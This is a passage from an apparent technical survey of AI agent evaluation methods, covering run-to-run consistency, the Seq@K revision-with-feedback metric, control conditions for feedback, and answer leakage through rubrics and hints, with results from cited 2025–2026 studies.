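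At temperature 0.7, Llama submitted an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks, it submitted an order in some runs and none in others. On 28, it changed a medical code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose between runs. On one task, it recorded a blood pressure of 118/77 in three ways: 118/77 under the systolic code, 118 under the diastolic code, and 77 under the diastolic code.

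The benchmark's verdict often did not reflect these differences. On 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed even though their orders differed. With Qwen at the same temperature, the orders differed on 10 of 20 tasks, and the verdict did not change on any of the ten.

Some of the differences were in the address the agent sent an order to. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two of these addresses on the real record server. The server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench, which doesn't carry out orders, reports success in both cases, so the agent gets no feedback that it made a mistake.

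These results show that agents can fail in different ways that all get the same verdict, but not that treatments differ between successful runs. On the two tasks where the agent passed every run but its orders differed, the procedure code was the same and only its label changed. Both models are also small and passed fewer than a third of their runs, so the rates don't carry over to stronger agents.

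The study's way of counting differences between runs is useful in other evaluations too. The share of tasks on which at least two runs differ can rise but not fall as evaluators add runs, so a figure from five runs isn't comparable with one from ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of run pairs that differ, averaged over the tasks with orders. At temperature 0.7, this share was 0.29 for Qwen and 0.78 for Llama.

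### Reliability on longer tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, average pass@1 was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on those of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on those of 30 to 120 minutes, and 52.1% on longer ones.

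The type of work mattered as much as its length. In software engineering, the average share of each task that agents completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would if errors at each step were independent. They treat a task of 5 to 30 minutes as two short tasks in a row and one of 30 to 120 minutes as four. If errors were independent, a model with a success rate of $p$ on short tasks should have success rates of $p^2$ and $p^4$ on these longer ones. They cite two models that did worse.

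Applying the same test to all ten models doesn't support their conclusion. For the 5-to-30-minute tasks, the average predicted success rate is 62% and the observed rate is 59.8%. For the 30-to-120-minute tasks, the prediction is 46% and the observed rate is 50.5%, with eight of the ten models doing better than predicted. The factor of four is also too small for these longer tasks, which take a person at least six times as long as the short ones. A larger factor would put the prediction even further below the observed rate.

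Khanal and colleagues suggest that models can do worse than predicted on longer tasks because errors cluster, as an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. But for a given error rate per step, clustering makes complete success more likely. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% when they always occur together. A model that does worse than predicted may instead find the steps in longer tasks harder.

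The study also provides less evidence about run-to-run consistency than its title suggests, because its main curves show pass@1 rather than pass^k. The variance it reports, which more than doubles on longer tasks for the strongest models, is between tasks and mostly follows from the average success rates. For MiniMax M2.5, the success rate fell from 93.9% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2% on the two longer ones. That drop alone raises $p(1-p)$ by a factor of 2.4, close to the measured 2.6.

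### When the path matters

One objection to measuring trajectories is that a good agent may have several ways to do a job. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, noting that a brainstorming tool should vary its output and that an agent with several approaches may cope better with obstacles. They suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the score in such cases.

Trajectory measures can be misleading. Khanal and colleagues flagged a "meltdown" when the variety of an agent's recent tool calls rose above a threshold, which in practice meant at least four different tools in five calls. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 were flagged most often, in 19% and 13% of runs, but they also completed the largest share of the work. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, writes a result and runs a test would meet the threshold while working normally.

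Outcomes alone are enough to measure consistency when the verifier checks everything that matters and the agent's intermediate actions leave no lasting effects. For example, the order in which a coding agent reads files in a disposable workspace doesn't matter if the tests are good and the cost is acceptable. When an agent acts on the outside world, evaluators need to check more than the final state. An agent that cancels a flight and then rebooks it might end with the correct reservation but risk losing the seat in between. For such tasks, evaluators should compare, across runs, the actions that change something, including their arguments and destinations, and ignore harmless differences such as the order of searches.

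An agent that takes the same steps in every run can still act unacceptably, for example by skipping an identity check each time. If a company requires that check, the evaluator should test for it directly in every run. Path consistency is more useful when an auditor has to approve a procedure after reading a few sample runs, because those runs don't reliably show what the agent will do next if it works differently each time.

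## Testing whether an agent can revise its work after feedback

Seq@K measures how often an agent solves a task within K successive attempts when it receives feedback after each failure, whereas the consistency measures above compare runs that start from scratch.

### How Seq@K works

In the programming tasks that Yen and colleagues used, a series of attempts goes as follows.

1. The model receives descriptions of two related Python functions, the second of which builds on the first, and a note that this is attempt 1 of 5. It submits its code.
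2. The verifier, a hidden test suite, runs the code. If every test passes, the series ends and the task counts as solved.
3. If a test fails, the harness returns feedback. In the most detailed mode, this shows up to two failed tests with the function call, the expected output and the actual output. It also tells the model not to hard-code these cases.
4. The model receives the task again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each, and submits a new version.
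5. The series continues until an attempt passes or the fifth one fails.

Let $h_{i,t}$ be the probability that attempt $t$ on task $i$ passes, given that all earlier attempts failed. A series fails only if every attempt fails, so for $M$ tasks

$$\text{Seq@}K = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-\prod_{t=1}^{K}(1-h_{i,t})\right].$$

If the model ignored the feedback and drew a new answer each time, $h_{i,t}$ would stay at $p_i$ and the formula would give pass@k. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing on its first attempt, 50% after one round of feedback and 10% after two. Its Seq@3 on that task is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 64%, while its pass@3 is 49%.

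To estimate Seq@K, an evaluator runs one or more series of attempts per task, starting each series with an empty history, and calculates the share of series that succeed. The standard pass@k estimator doesn't work because it treats attempts as interchangeable. Series of five attempts also give Seq@1 to Seq@4, since the evaluator can check which tasks the model had solved by each attempt. These shorter scores are approximate if the prompt tells the model it has five attempts, because it might work differently if it expected fewer.

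The idea is not new. *CP-Agent* (2026) describes Refine@K, a measure of the same form from ICPC-Eval, a competitive programming benchmark.

### What to fix before the test

A Seq@K score means little unless the evaluator reports the type of feedback, the history the model sees, the verifier, the attempt budget, the temperature and, for agents that edit files, whether each attempt starts from the original files.

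Feedback helps more when the first prompt leaves something out. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of one code-generation tool. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by about 5% in the version whose first prompt included the tests, and almost tenfold in the version where the model saw test results only as feedback. The two versions later converged, so much of the second version's gain came from information that the first version had from the start.

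Faulty tasks can produce the same effect. Yen and colleagues found that in 15 of their 100 coding tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt never named. An agent making independent retries could pass only by guessing the name, whereas detailed feedback revealed it. They removed these tasks from their main coding comparisons, but other defects may remain.

Feedback can also lead a model to satisfy the visible tests at the expense of others. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed repairs of real Python bugs, then ran each project's full test suite on the retries that passed the bug's own tests. Retries made with the previous attempt's test output broke other tests more often than those made without it. The researchers added this check after seeing their main results, and it doesn't establish the cause, but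 the result is a good reason to keep some tests out of the feedback.

The right number of attempts to allow depends on the task. Kiecker and colleagues allowed up to ten repairs in six combinations of tools and datasets, and most of the gain came in the first three or four. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, allowed eight revisions. On tasks that required an exact word count, several models were still improving in the later rounds, while on tasks that required particular words in particular places, most gains came early. Reporting the score after every attempt avoids tying the result to one limit.

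Temperature affects how revision compares with pass@k. A low temperature makes independent retries more alike, but revisions can still differ because each one starts from a longer prompt. Yen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for both retries and revisions in their main comparisons.

### Rankings with and without feedback

Yen and colleagues tested 16 models on seven benchmark variants covering instruction following, specialist reasoning, medical answers, research reports and code. They collected 471 runs, each consisting of one model working through a whole set of tasks. No benchmark included all 16 models, and only four models attempted the coding tasks. The table shows their scores with five attempts, averaged over three repetitions. The Seq@5 scores use the detailed test feedback.

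| Model | HumanEval Pro, pass@5 | HumanEval Pro, Seq@5 | MBPP Pro, pass@5 | MBPP Pro, Seq@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 97.5% | 63.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 89.2% | 52.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 45.8% | 45.2% | 67.4% |

On HumanEval Pro, Gemini 3 Flash ranked last without feedback and second with it. Feedback widened the gap between the best and worst model from 10.8 to 51.7 points, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from 12.5 to 52.5. The gap also grew on MBPP Pro, but the interval for that increase includes zero.

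Feedback had the opposite effect on AdvancedIF, where a rubric lists the instructions an answer must follow and the feedback gives a verdict on each one. The gap between the best and worst of seven models shrank from 33.3 to 6.7 points. Four models solved all 30 tasks, so the test could no longer separate them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found similar saturation in *RefineBench*, which has 1,000 problems. When the feedback listed the checklist items an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% by the fifth turn. A small gap may therefore mean that the feedback makes the tasks easy. Allowing fewer attempts or giving less explicit feedback might bring the differences back.

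Across 26 combinations of models and benchmarks, pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation arises because both scores include the first attempt, so Yen and colleagues also compared the gains from attempts 2 to 5 under each protocol. The correlation between these gains was −0.08. They conclude that a model's gain from independent retries poorly predicts its gain from feedback.

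The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the figure suggests. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, and it was calculated as if the 26 combinations were independent, although the same models and benchmarks recur. In 11 of the combinations, independent retries added nothing, usually because the model solved almost none of the tasks without feedback. On AdvancedIF, most models reached or nearly reached 100% with feedback, so their gain depends mainly on how many tasks they failed at first. The changed rankings in coding are better evidence that the two abilities differ.

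Many of the comparisons also rest on few tasks. Pass@1 and Seq@1 both measure a first attempt, with only small differences in the prompt. Yet on AdvancedIF, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.3% on one and 56.7% on the other, a difference of four tasks out of 30.

Seq@K also doesn't compare models on the same repairs, because each model revises its own failures. A model that solves the easy tasks on the first try is left with the hard ones. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by giving different models the same first drafts. On 240 exact-length tasks starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama eventually succeeded on 76.2% and Qwen3 14B on 17.1%. Llama's lead was even larger on Qwen's drafts. This design measures revision ability alone, while Seq@K better reflects what a user would get from one model.

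### Choosing a model on a few tasks

Yen and colleagues tested whether these differences matter when choosing a model. They split each coding benchmark in half and repeatedly drew ten calibration tasks from one half. All four models attempted those tasks three times, and the researchers picked the model with the highest score. They then looked up the chosen model's Seq@5 on the other half.

On HumanEval Pro, the models picked by pass@5 later solved 70.8% of tasks on average, while those picked by Seq@3 solved 96.8%, a gain of 26 points (95% interval 7 to 45). On MBPP Pro, the corresponding success rates were 90.2% and 98.4%. Calibration with Seq@3 cost slightly less on average because many series stopped early.

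Picking one of the four models at random would give an average of 72.5% on HumanEval Pro, based on the scores in the table, so choosing by Pass@5 was no better than chance there. But this was a favourable case for Seq@3, because two of the four models were far better than the others at using test feedback, and the calibration tasks used the same kind of feedback as the final test. Choosing between more similar models would take more tasks.

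### Reading the revision record

Two models with the same Seq@5 can get there at different speeds. Yen and colleagues describe this with the share of the total gain that comes from the first retry and the share from the last:

$$\text{early share} = \frac{\text{Seq@}2-\text{Seq@}1}{\text{Seq@}5-\text{Seq@}1}, \qquad \text{last share} = \frac{\text{Seq@}5-\text{Seq@}4}{\text{Seq@}5-\text{Seq@}1}.$$

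On 30 specialist reasoning tasks from CLBench, Gemini 3 Flash solved one task on its first attempt and eight by the last retry. It solved six of the seven additional tasks on the first retry, so its early share was 0.86. Claude Opus 4.7 went from zero to 15 tasks, adding five on the first retry and one on the last, for an early share of 0.33 and a last share of 0.07. Gemini would suit a product that allows only one revision, while Opus would benefit from more.

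With so few tasks, these shares are unstable. They also depend on the feedback. Qwen3.6 Max had an early share of 0.20 in this test, but 0.57 and 0.50 in two other runs with a different critic, grader and note about the number of attempts. Further attempts may still help even when the last share is zero. GPT-5.2 gained only one task on its third attempt, then five on its fourth and none on its fifth.

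The record can also show whether the model changed anything. In coding, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0% for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one of the faulty tasks, the feedback included the function name that the tests called. On its fourth attempt, Qwen noted the mismatch and attributed it to a copying error in the task, but kept the old name. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt.

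Evaluators should look for retries that nearly copy the failed attempt, as well as exact copies. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that when small code models saw their failed program, the share of retries whose text was more than 95% similar to it rose from 2–14% to 33–68%.

An agent may change its answer and still ignore the feedback. In one AdvancedIF task, the assistant gives advice on side jobs and must decline other topics. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered instead of declining. After feedback pointed this out, GPT-5.2 kept its argument about AI and painting in each revision and changed only the recommended side job, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions, and all five attempts failed.

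Yen and colleagues measured how common this is by having Claude Opus 5.5 list the changes each piece of feedback requested and judge whether the next attempt made them. Of 842 revisions, 22% addressed none of the requests, 34% addressed some and 44% addressed all. A second Claude model put revisions in the same category 80% of the time, but agreement was lower on the specialist reasoning tasks. No humans checked the labels, and Claude models wrote some of the revisions. The count excludes 131 revisions whose feedback contained no valid request, for example because a test contradicted the task description.

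### Repairs that break something else

A revision that addresses all the feedback can still fail if it breaks a requirement that the previous attempt met. In another CLBench task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 numbered requirements.

| Attempt | Requirements that failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 |
| 3 | 4, 16 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 |

The number of failures fell from four to one, but the task never passed. The fifth attempt met requirement 4, which was to flag damaging generalisations about groups in the podcast. But it failed requirement 11 because it proposed rewrites of material with serious ethical problems instead of escalating it. Small risks add up when a task has many requirements. If a revision has a 2% chance of breaking each of 17 requirements that already pass, it has a 29% chance of breaking at least one.

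Seq@K doesn't show such setbacks because it can never fall as K grows. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) criticise the use of this kind of cumulative score in studies of code that configures cloud services. They examined 5,968 series of up to five repairs and ran a set of security checks after each repair. The best pass rate so far kept rising, but the actual rate fell from 83.4% after the fourth repair to 82.6% after the fifth. The cumulative score is useful to someone who can recognise and keep the best version, but someone who takes the last version needs the score of each attempt.

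The count of broken checks also depends on how evaluators treat a security check that covers several resources, such as an encryption check on two storage buckets. Agyekum and Santos first counted a regression whenever a check passed for any resource before a repair and failed for any resource after it, which happened in 13.8% of series. This includes cases where one bucket passed and the other failed both times, so nothing had changed. They then counted only checks that went from passing for every resource to failing for every resource, which happened in 3.3% of series. This rule misses a repair that removes encryption from only one of the two buckets. The true rate lies between the two figures, and evaluators can find it by tracking each resource separately.

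### When the verifier is a model

Only the coding benchmarks used tests to decide success. On the others, a language model graded each attempt, so every extra attempt gave it another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, independently each time. A model that gave only bad answers would still pass 23% of the tasks within five attempts. A revision can also appear successful when the grader wrongly rejects a good first answer and then accepts a nearly identical second one.

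In the podcast task, GPT-5.2 passed requirement 16 from the fourth attempt onwards partly because the grader had become more lenient about it. On AdvancedIF, the usual grader was Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test. Sonnet rose from last on pass@5 to joint first on Seq@5. Favouritism alone doesn't easily explain the rise, since the same grader scored both protocols, but Sonnet may be better at satisfying its own criteria once it sees the verdicts. Regrading a sample of final answers with a different model, without showing it the earlier attempts, would help check this.

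Jiang and colleagues avoided grading errors by using requirements that a program can check, such as word counts and forbidden words. They tested 19 models on three types of cases, with 480 of each type, and the feedback always listed every remaining violation. Average success after eight revisions ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models therefore differ in how well they use feedback even when it is complete and correct. However, relying on requirements that a program can check made the tasks much simpler than writing a medical answer or a research report.

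### How much history to keep

Showing the model all its earlier attempts makes each prompt longer and more expensive. Yen and colleagues compared this with showing it a summary, using the same model, feedback and budget.

| Benchmark | Change in success rate with a summary (points) |
|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −14.4 |
| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | −7.2 |
| CLBench specialist reasoning | −6.1 |
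| AdvancedIF | −0.5 |
| HumanEval Pro | +0.5 |
| MBPP Pro | +1.8 |

One possible explanation is that a long medical answer already meets many criteria, and when a model has to rewrite it from a summary, the new answer may no longer meet some of them. The HealthBench figure comes from only two models on 60 tasks, so it may differ for other models or tasks.

Ye and colleagues also found little difference in coding between retrying with a shortened transcript of the failure and retrying with a lesson that the model had written from the same transcript. Their agent retried each failed repair once each way. The difference in success rate (lesson minus transcript) was −1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.7 to 4.9, and the lesson required an extra model call.

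Removing the history altogether is a bigger change. *A-ProS* (2026) reports that one pair of models solved 40.4% of 47 competitive programming problems with the full history and 29.8% without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but keeping the history made the models repeat the same kind of error only about a third as often. Jiang and colleagues removed earlier dialogue at matched points in failing series, leaving only the current draft and feedback. This changed how often the models stopped repeating themselves, but didn't reliably raise final success.

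### From single answers to agent tasks

Most tasks in the Seq@K study ask for a single answer. An agent that revises a large program must also find the relevant files, reproduce the failure and check its repair. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in real code repositories. When the work failed its checks, the agent received a report of the failure and could revise the code up to twice before the next request. Only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct. In 20.9% of the cases where an agent repaired the requirement in the report, another requirement was still unmet.

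These figures aren't directly comparable with Seq@K scores, because each stage also had to satisfy all earlier requests. But they suggest that high scores on short coding problems won't carry over to repository work. In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either hadn't checked the feature as a user would use it or had tested only an internal part. A model can't make this mistake on a benchmark that requires only single answers.

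### Progress inside a single run

Agents also receive information during an attempt, such as an error from a command. This doesn't count as feedback in Seq@K, but evaluators can still examine how the agent responds. *TIDE* (2026) proposes three measures of these responses and applies them to puzzles, a simulated household (AlfWorld) and a simulated shop.

The first measure rewards early success. If $P_t$ is the share of tasks solved within $t$ turns and $t_{\text{max}}$ is the turn limit, the area under variation is

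$$\text{AUV} = \frac{1}{t_{\text{max}}}\sum_{t=0}^{t_{\text{max}}-1}\frac{P_t+P_{t+1}}{2}.$$

With a limit of 20 turns, a task solved on turn 5 contributes 0.775 and one solved on turn 15 contributes 0.275. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both completed 80.7% of the household tasks, but Gemini's AUV was 62.9% and DeepSeek's was 59.0% because Gemini finished sooner. Evaluations should report AUV alongside the success rate, since a fast agent that fails often can have the same AUV as a slow one that fails less. On the same tasks, gpt-oss-120b succeeded 50.7% of the time and GLM-4-32B 37.9%, yet both had an AUV of 29.0%.

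*TIDE* treats a rising $P_t$ as improvement during the run. But $P_t$ would also rise for a perfect agent with no mistakes to learn from, because finding a mug, washing it and putting it away takes several turns.

The loop ratio comes closer to measuring whether an agent responds to failure. It is the share of actions that immediately repeat a sequence that has just returned the environment to the same state. If an agent in a maze walks into the same wall three times in a row, the first try counts as exploration and the other two as a loop, so the loop ratio for a run of ten actions would be 20%. On the grid puzzle FrozenLake, the ratio was 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and zero for DeepSeek-V3.2. The ratio doesn't count cases where an agent makes the same mistake in slightly different ways.

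The third measure, the memory index, is the agent's AUV with the full history of the run minus its AUV with only the task and the current state. DeepSeek-V3.2's AUV in the household fell from 59.0% to zero without the history, because the agent had to remember where it had seen things. On FrozenLake, where the current state shows the whole grid, Phi-4-reasoning did 21.9 points better without the history. Four small models had a lower AUV with a summary of the history than with the full history in 19 of 20 comparisons.

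Evaluators can calculate AUV and the loop ratio from saved trajectories, while the memory index requires new runs. *TIDE* analyzes existing records from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. One agent, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, had an AUV of 5.3% in runs with loops and 26.3% in runs without them. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so the difference doesn't show how much the agent would gain if it stopped repeating itself.

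## Separating the effect of feedback from the effect of another attempt

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If it can retry once after a failure, it succeeds 75% of the time, even if it learns nothing from the first attempt. An evaluator who gave it feedback before the retry might credit the feedback with the whole 25-point gain.

If a series stops at its first success, as in Seq@K, extra attempts can raise the score even when the agent ignores the feedback, and they can never lower it. This problem doesn't arise if the evaluator always scores the last attempt. A fresh last attempt is no better on average than a fresh first one, so an agent that succeeds on half of its fresh attempts would still score 50%.

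To find out what the feedback added, an evaluator needs control conditions with the same number of attempts.

| Condition | What the agent sees before its next attempt | What it adds to the condition above |
|---|---|---|
| Independent retry | Only the task | Another chance (compared with a single attempt) |
| Revision with history but no message | Its earlier attempts and a request to revise | Seeing its own work |
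| Bare failure notice | The same, and a statement that the attempt failed | Knowing that it failed |
| Self-written feedback | The same, and its own critique | Writing a diagnosis |
| Outside feedback | Its earlier attempts, and test results or a critique from someone else | Information from outside the agent |

Independent retry is the most important control, because users can do it without building a feedback system at all.

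### When seeing a failed attempt hurts

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* compares several of these conditions on 378 short Python tasks, using three sizes of a Qwen coding model. Each model answered every task once and had up to eight retries after a failure. All the conditions started from the same first answers. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Condition | 1.5B parameters | 3B | 7B |
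|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Independent retries | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and failure notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, the test output seems to add 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with independent retries. The likely reason is that the models often copied their failed program almost unchanged, and a weak first answer is a poor starting point. Seeing the first answer hurt stronger models less. It lowered the score by 13.8 points for a DeepSeek model that solved 20% of tasks on the first attempt, but by only about 2 points for the 7B Qwen model.

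A failure message also makes the prompt longer and changes its layout, which could affect the result whatever the message says. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, controlled for this with a placebo that gave general advice in the same template and with the same number of bullet points as the real feedback. The test covered 290 combinations of small models and tasks in which eight earlier answers had all failed. With four new attempts each, independent retries solved 26. Showing the failed program solved 8, adding the placebo to it solved 11, and adding facts from the failed tests instead solved 26. The facts helped when the prompt included the failed program, but this solved no more combinations than starting again.

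Small agents that call tools can have the same problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models and found that all of them became more likely to make a particular call after seeing it fail. When the models always chose their most likely output, they repeated the exact failed call on 19% of items, although they would not have made that call on any of the items before seeing it fail. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript rather than from the error message.

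Stronger models can benefit from minimal feedback. Yen and colleagues gave coding models their earlier attempts and a bare notice that the last one had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.7% of the HumanEval Pro tasks this way, 26 points more than with independent retries. The notice made no difference for Qwen3 Coder Flash, so evaluators can't assume that the result for a small model will hold for a large one. A possible explanation for the difference is that a model misreads a task the same way on every independent attempt, while a failure notice prompts a capable model to try another reading.

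### Thirteen models as students and teachers

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. They paired each model as student with every model as teacher, including itself, for a total of 169 pairs. The student attempted a problem, and if a program judged the answer wrong, the teacher wrote feedback without stating the final answer. The student could make up to ten attempts and saw only the most recent exchange.

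The experiments used four sets of problems: olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages (Linguini) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). In the main experiment, the teacher didn't have the correct answer, but it saw test results for the programs and some diagnostics for the grid puzzles. In the no-feedback condition, the student saw its last attempt and a request for a corrected solution. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first attempt to the tenth.

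| Problems | No feedback | Self-written feedback | Average over all teachers | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, students gained 36.9 points with their best teacher and 20.7 points when they revised without feedback. The feedback itself therefore accounts for 16.2 points, less than half of the total gain.

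The 16.2-point gain is also an overestimate, because Cupiał and colleagues chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results on the same problems, and some teachers will have ranked first partly by luck. The average over all teachers is only 7.6 points above the no-feedback condition. But the same model, Gemma 4 26B, was the best teacher for 10 of the 13 students, which suggests that much of its advantage was real. The benefit of a well-chosen teacher is therefore probably between 7.6 and 16.2 points. Choosing each student's teacher on half of the problems and measuring the gain on the other half would remove the bias.

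The effect of self-written feedback varied widely. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's final accuracy on Omni-MATH from 34.4% to 62.9%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 67.8% to 61.5%. Six of the 13 students did worse with their own feedback than with none.

One of the comparisons on ARC-AGI-1 is faulty because something other than feedback must have differed between the conditions. Gemma 4 31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the no-feedback runs and 53.3% in the self-feedback runs. First attempts come before any feedback, so these rates should have been equal. Comparing first-attempt success rates is an easy check for such faults, and using the same first attempts in each condition avoids them.

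The study also has no independent retries. If seeing an old answer hurts some of the smaller students, as it did in the coding experiments, they might have gained more than 20.7 points by starting over. The benefit of feedback over independent retries would then be smaller than its benefit over unguided revision.

When the teacher is stronger than the student, a user could give the task to the teacher instead. Llama 3.1 8B reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH with Gemma 4 26B as its teacher, while Gemma reached 67.2% by solving the problems itself with its own feedback. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) describes a related case in which a stronger model that was supposed to review a weak draft solved the problem from scratch instead. Running the stronger model without the draft shows whether the draft contributed anything.

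### Normalised gain

A student that solves most problems at once has little room to improve. Normalised gain adjusts for this by dividing the improvement by the share of problems that the first attempt failed:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ attempts} - \text{accuracy after 1}}{1-\text{accuracy after 1}}.$$

On Omni-MATH with its best teacher, GPT-OSS-120B went from 54.7% to 69.7%, a normalised gain of 15.0/45.3, or 33%. Gemma 4 31B went from 41.8% to 72.9%, a normalised gain of 53%. Gemma started with more failures and corrected a larger share of them.

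Normalised gain still includes the effect of extra attempts. The agent with a 50% chance of success has a normalised gain of 50% after one retry without feedback. In the no-feedback condition, the normalised gains were 31% for GPT-OSS-120B and 41% for Gemma 4 31B. Feedback added about 2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 12 for Gemma, even with the best teacher chosen after the results were known.

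Cupiał and colleagues also asked whether the student or the teacher matters more. Across the four sets of problems, the student's identity explained 80% to 96% of the variation in raw gain across student-teacher pairs, and the teacher's identity explained 1% to 13%. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the student's ability to use feedback.

The figures don't establish that gains depend more on the student than on the teacher, because the raw gain includes what each student would have gained without feedback, which doesn't depend on the teacher. Subtracting each student's no-feedback gain before comparing students would be fairer. The students also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which increases their share of the variation. The choice of teacher still matters for any given student. On Omni-MATH, a student's final accuracy was on average 15.8 points higher with its best teacher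 than with its worst.

A more direct test of whether a model uses feedback is to vary the feedback and keep the draft the same. Jiang and colleagues did this with requests to add or delete an exact number of words. If a model uses the request, its edits should grow with the number of words requested. Gemma 2 9B's edits followed the requests fairly closely. The median length of Qwen3 30B-A3B's text did not change for any tested request between deleting 10 words and adding 20. This method needs no retry control because every condition gets the same number of attempts.

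### Critics with and without the rubric

On written tasks, a critic may help because it reads the answer carefully or because it has information about how the answer will be graded. Yen and colleagues separated these two effects on 30 specialist reasoning tasks from CLBench, each with a rubric of requirements. They took the requirements that a model's first attempt failed and counted how many its best later attempt met. The table gives the combined results for five models.

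| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Earlier attempts and a failure notice | 34.4% |
| Earlier attempts and critiques from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Earlier attempts and critiques from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Independent retries repaired more than a third of the failed requirements because the model had several more attempts and the researchers counted the best one. The failure notice made no clear difference compared with independent retries (−2.1 points, 95% interval from −11.5 to 5.8).

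Access to the rubric doubled the share of repairs. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the critique also changed from questions to direct instructions between the last two conditions. The other three models received questions in both conditions, and their repair rates still rose by 28 to 42 percentage points. Access to the rubric therefore mattered much more than having a critic.

### When feedback gives away part of the answer

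Some rubrics contain requirements that nobody could reliably guess from the task. In one CLBench task, the assistant coaches women in strength training, and a user who plays for a men's netball team asks for a training plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused, as the rubric required, but failed because it didn't explicitly give the user's gender as the reason. A critic would have had little reason to ask for that wording unless it had seen the rubric. Feedback from a critic with the rubric can therefore reveal the missing requirement, much as the test feedback revealed the missing function names in the faulty coding tasks.

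Test results can reveal answers too, as the expected outputs in the coding feedback did. Such feedback is realistic for a developer who has a test suite. Someone who asks an agent to solve a mathematics problem usually doesn't know the answer, so results obtained with feedback from a teacher who does would overstate what the agent could achieve in use.

Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues used feedback of this kind in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*. The tasks were 55 small machine-learning projects from the DevAI benchmark, where some requirements count only if earlier ones pass. An interviewer model, which could see a reference solution, gave hints until it judged the project complete or reached the limit on rounds. With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, the average percentage of requirements met changed as follows.

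| Model under test | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0% | 45.6% |
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.6% | 58.9% |

In one case, o3-mini had loaded data from a local file instead of the required online dataset. The hint gave it the exact loading function, dataset name and configuration. All five models improved most on requirements about datasets and the software environment, where a hint could supply a missing detail. A colleague who knew the project might give the same information, but copying it doesn't show that the model can diagnose a fault.

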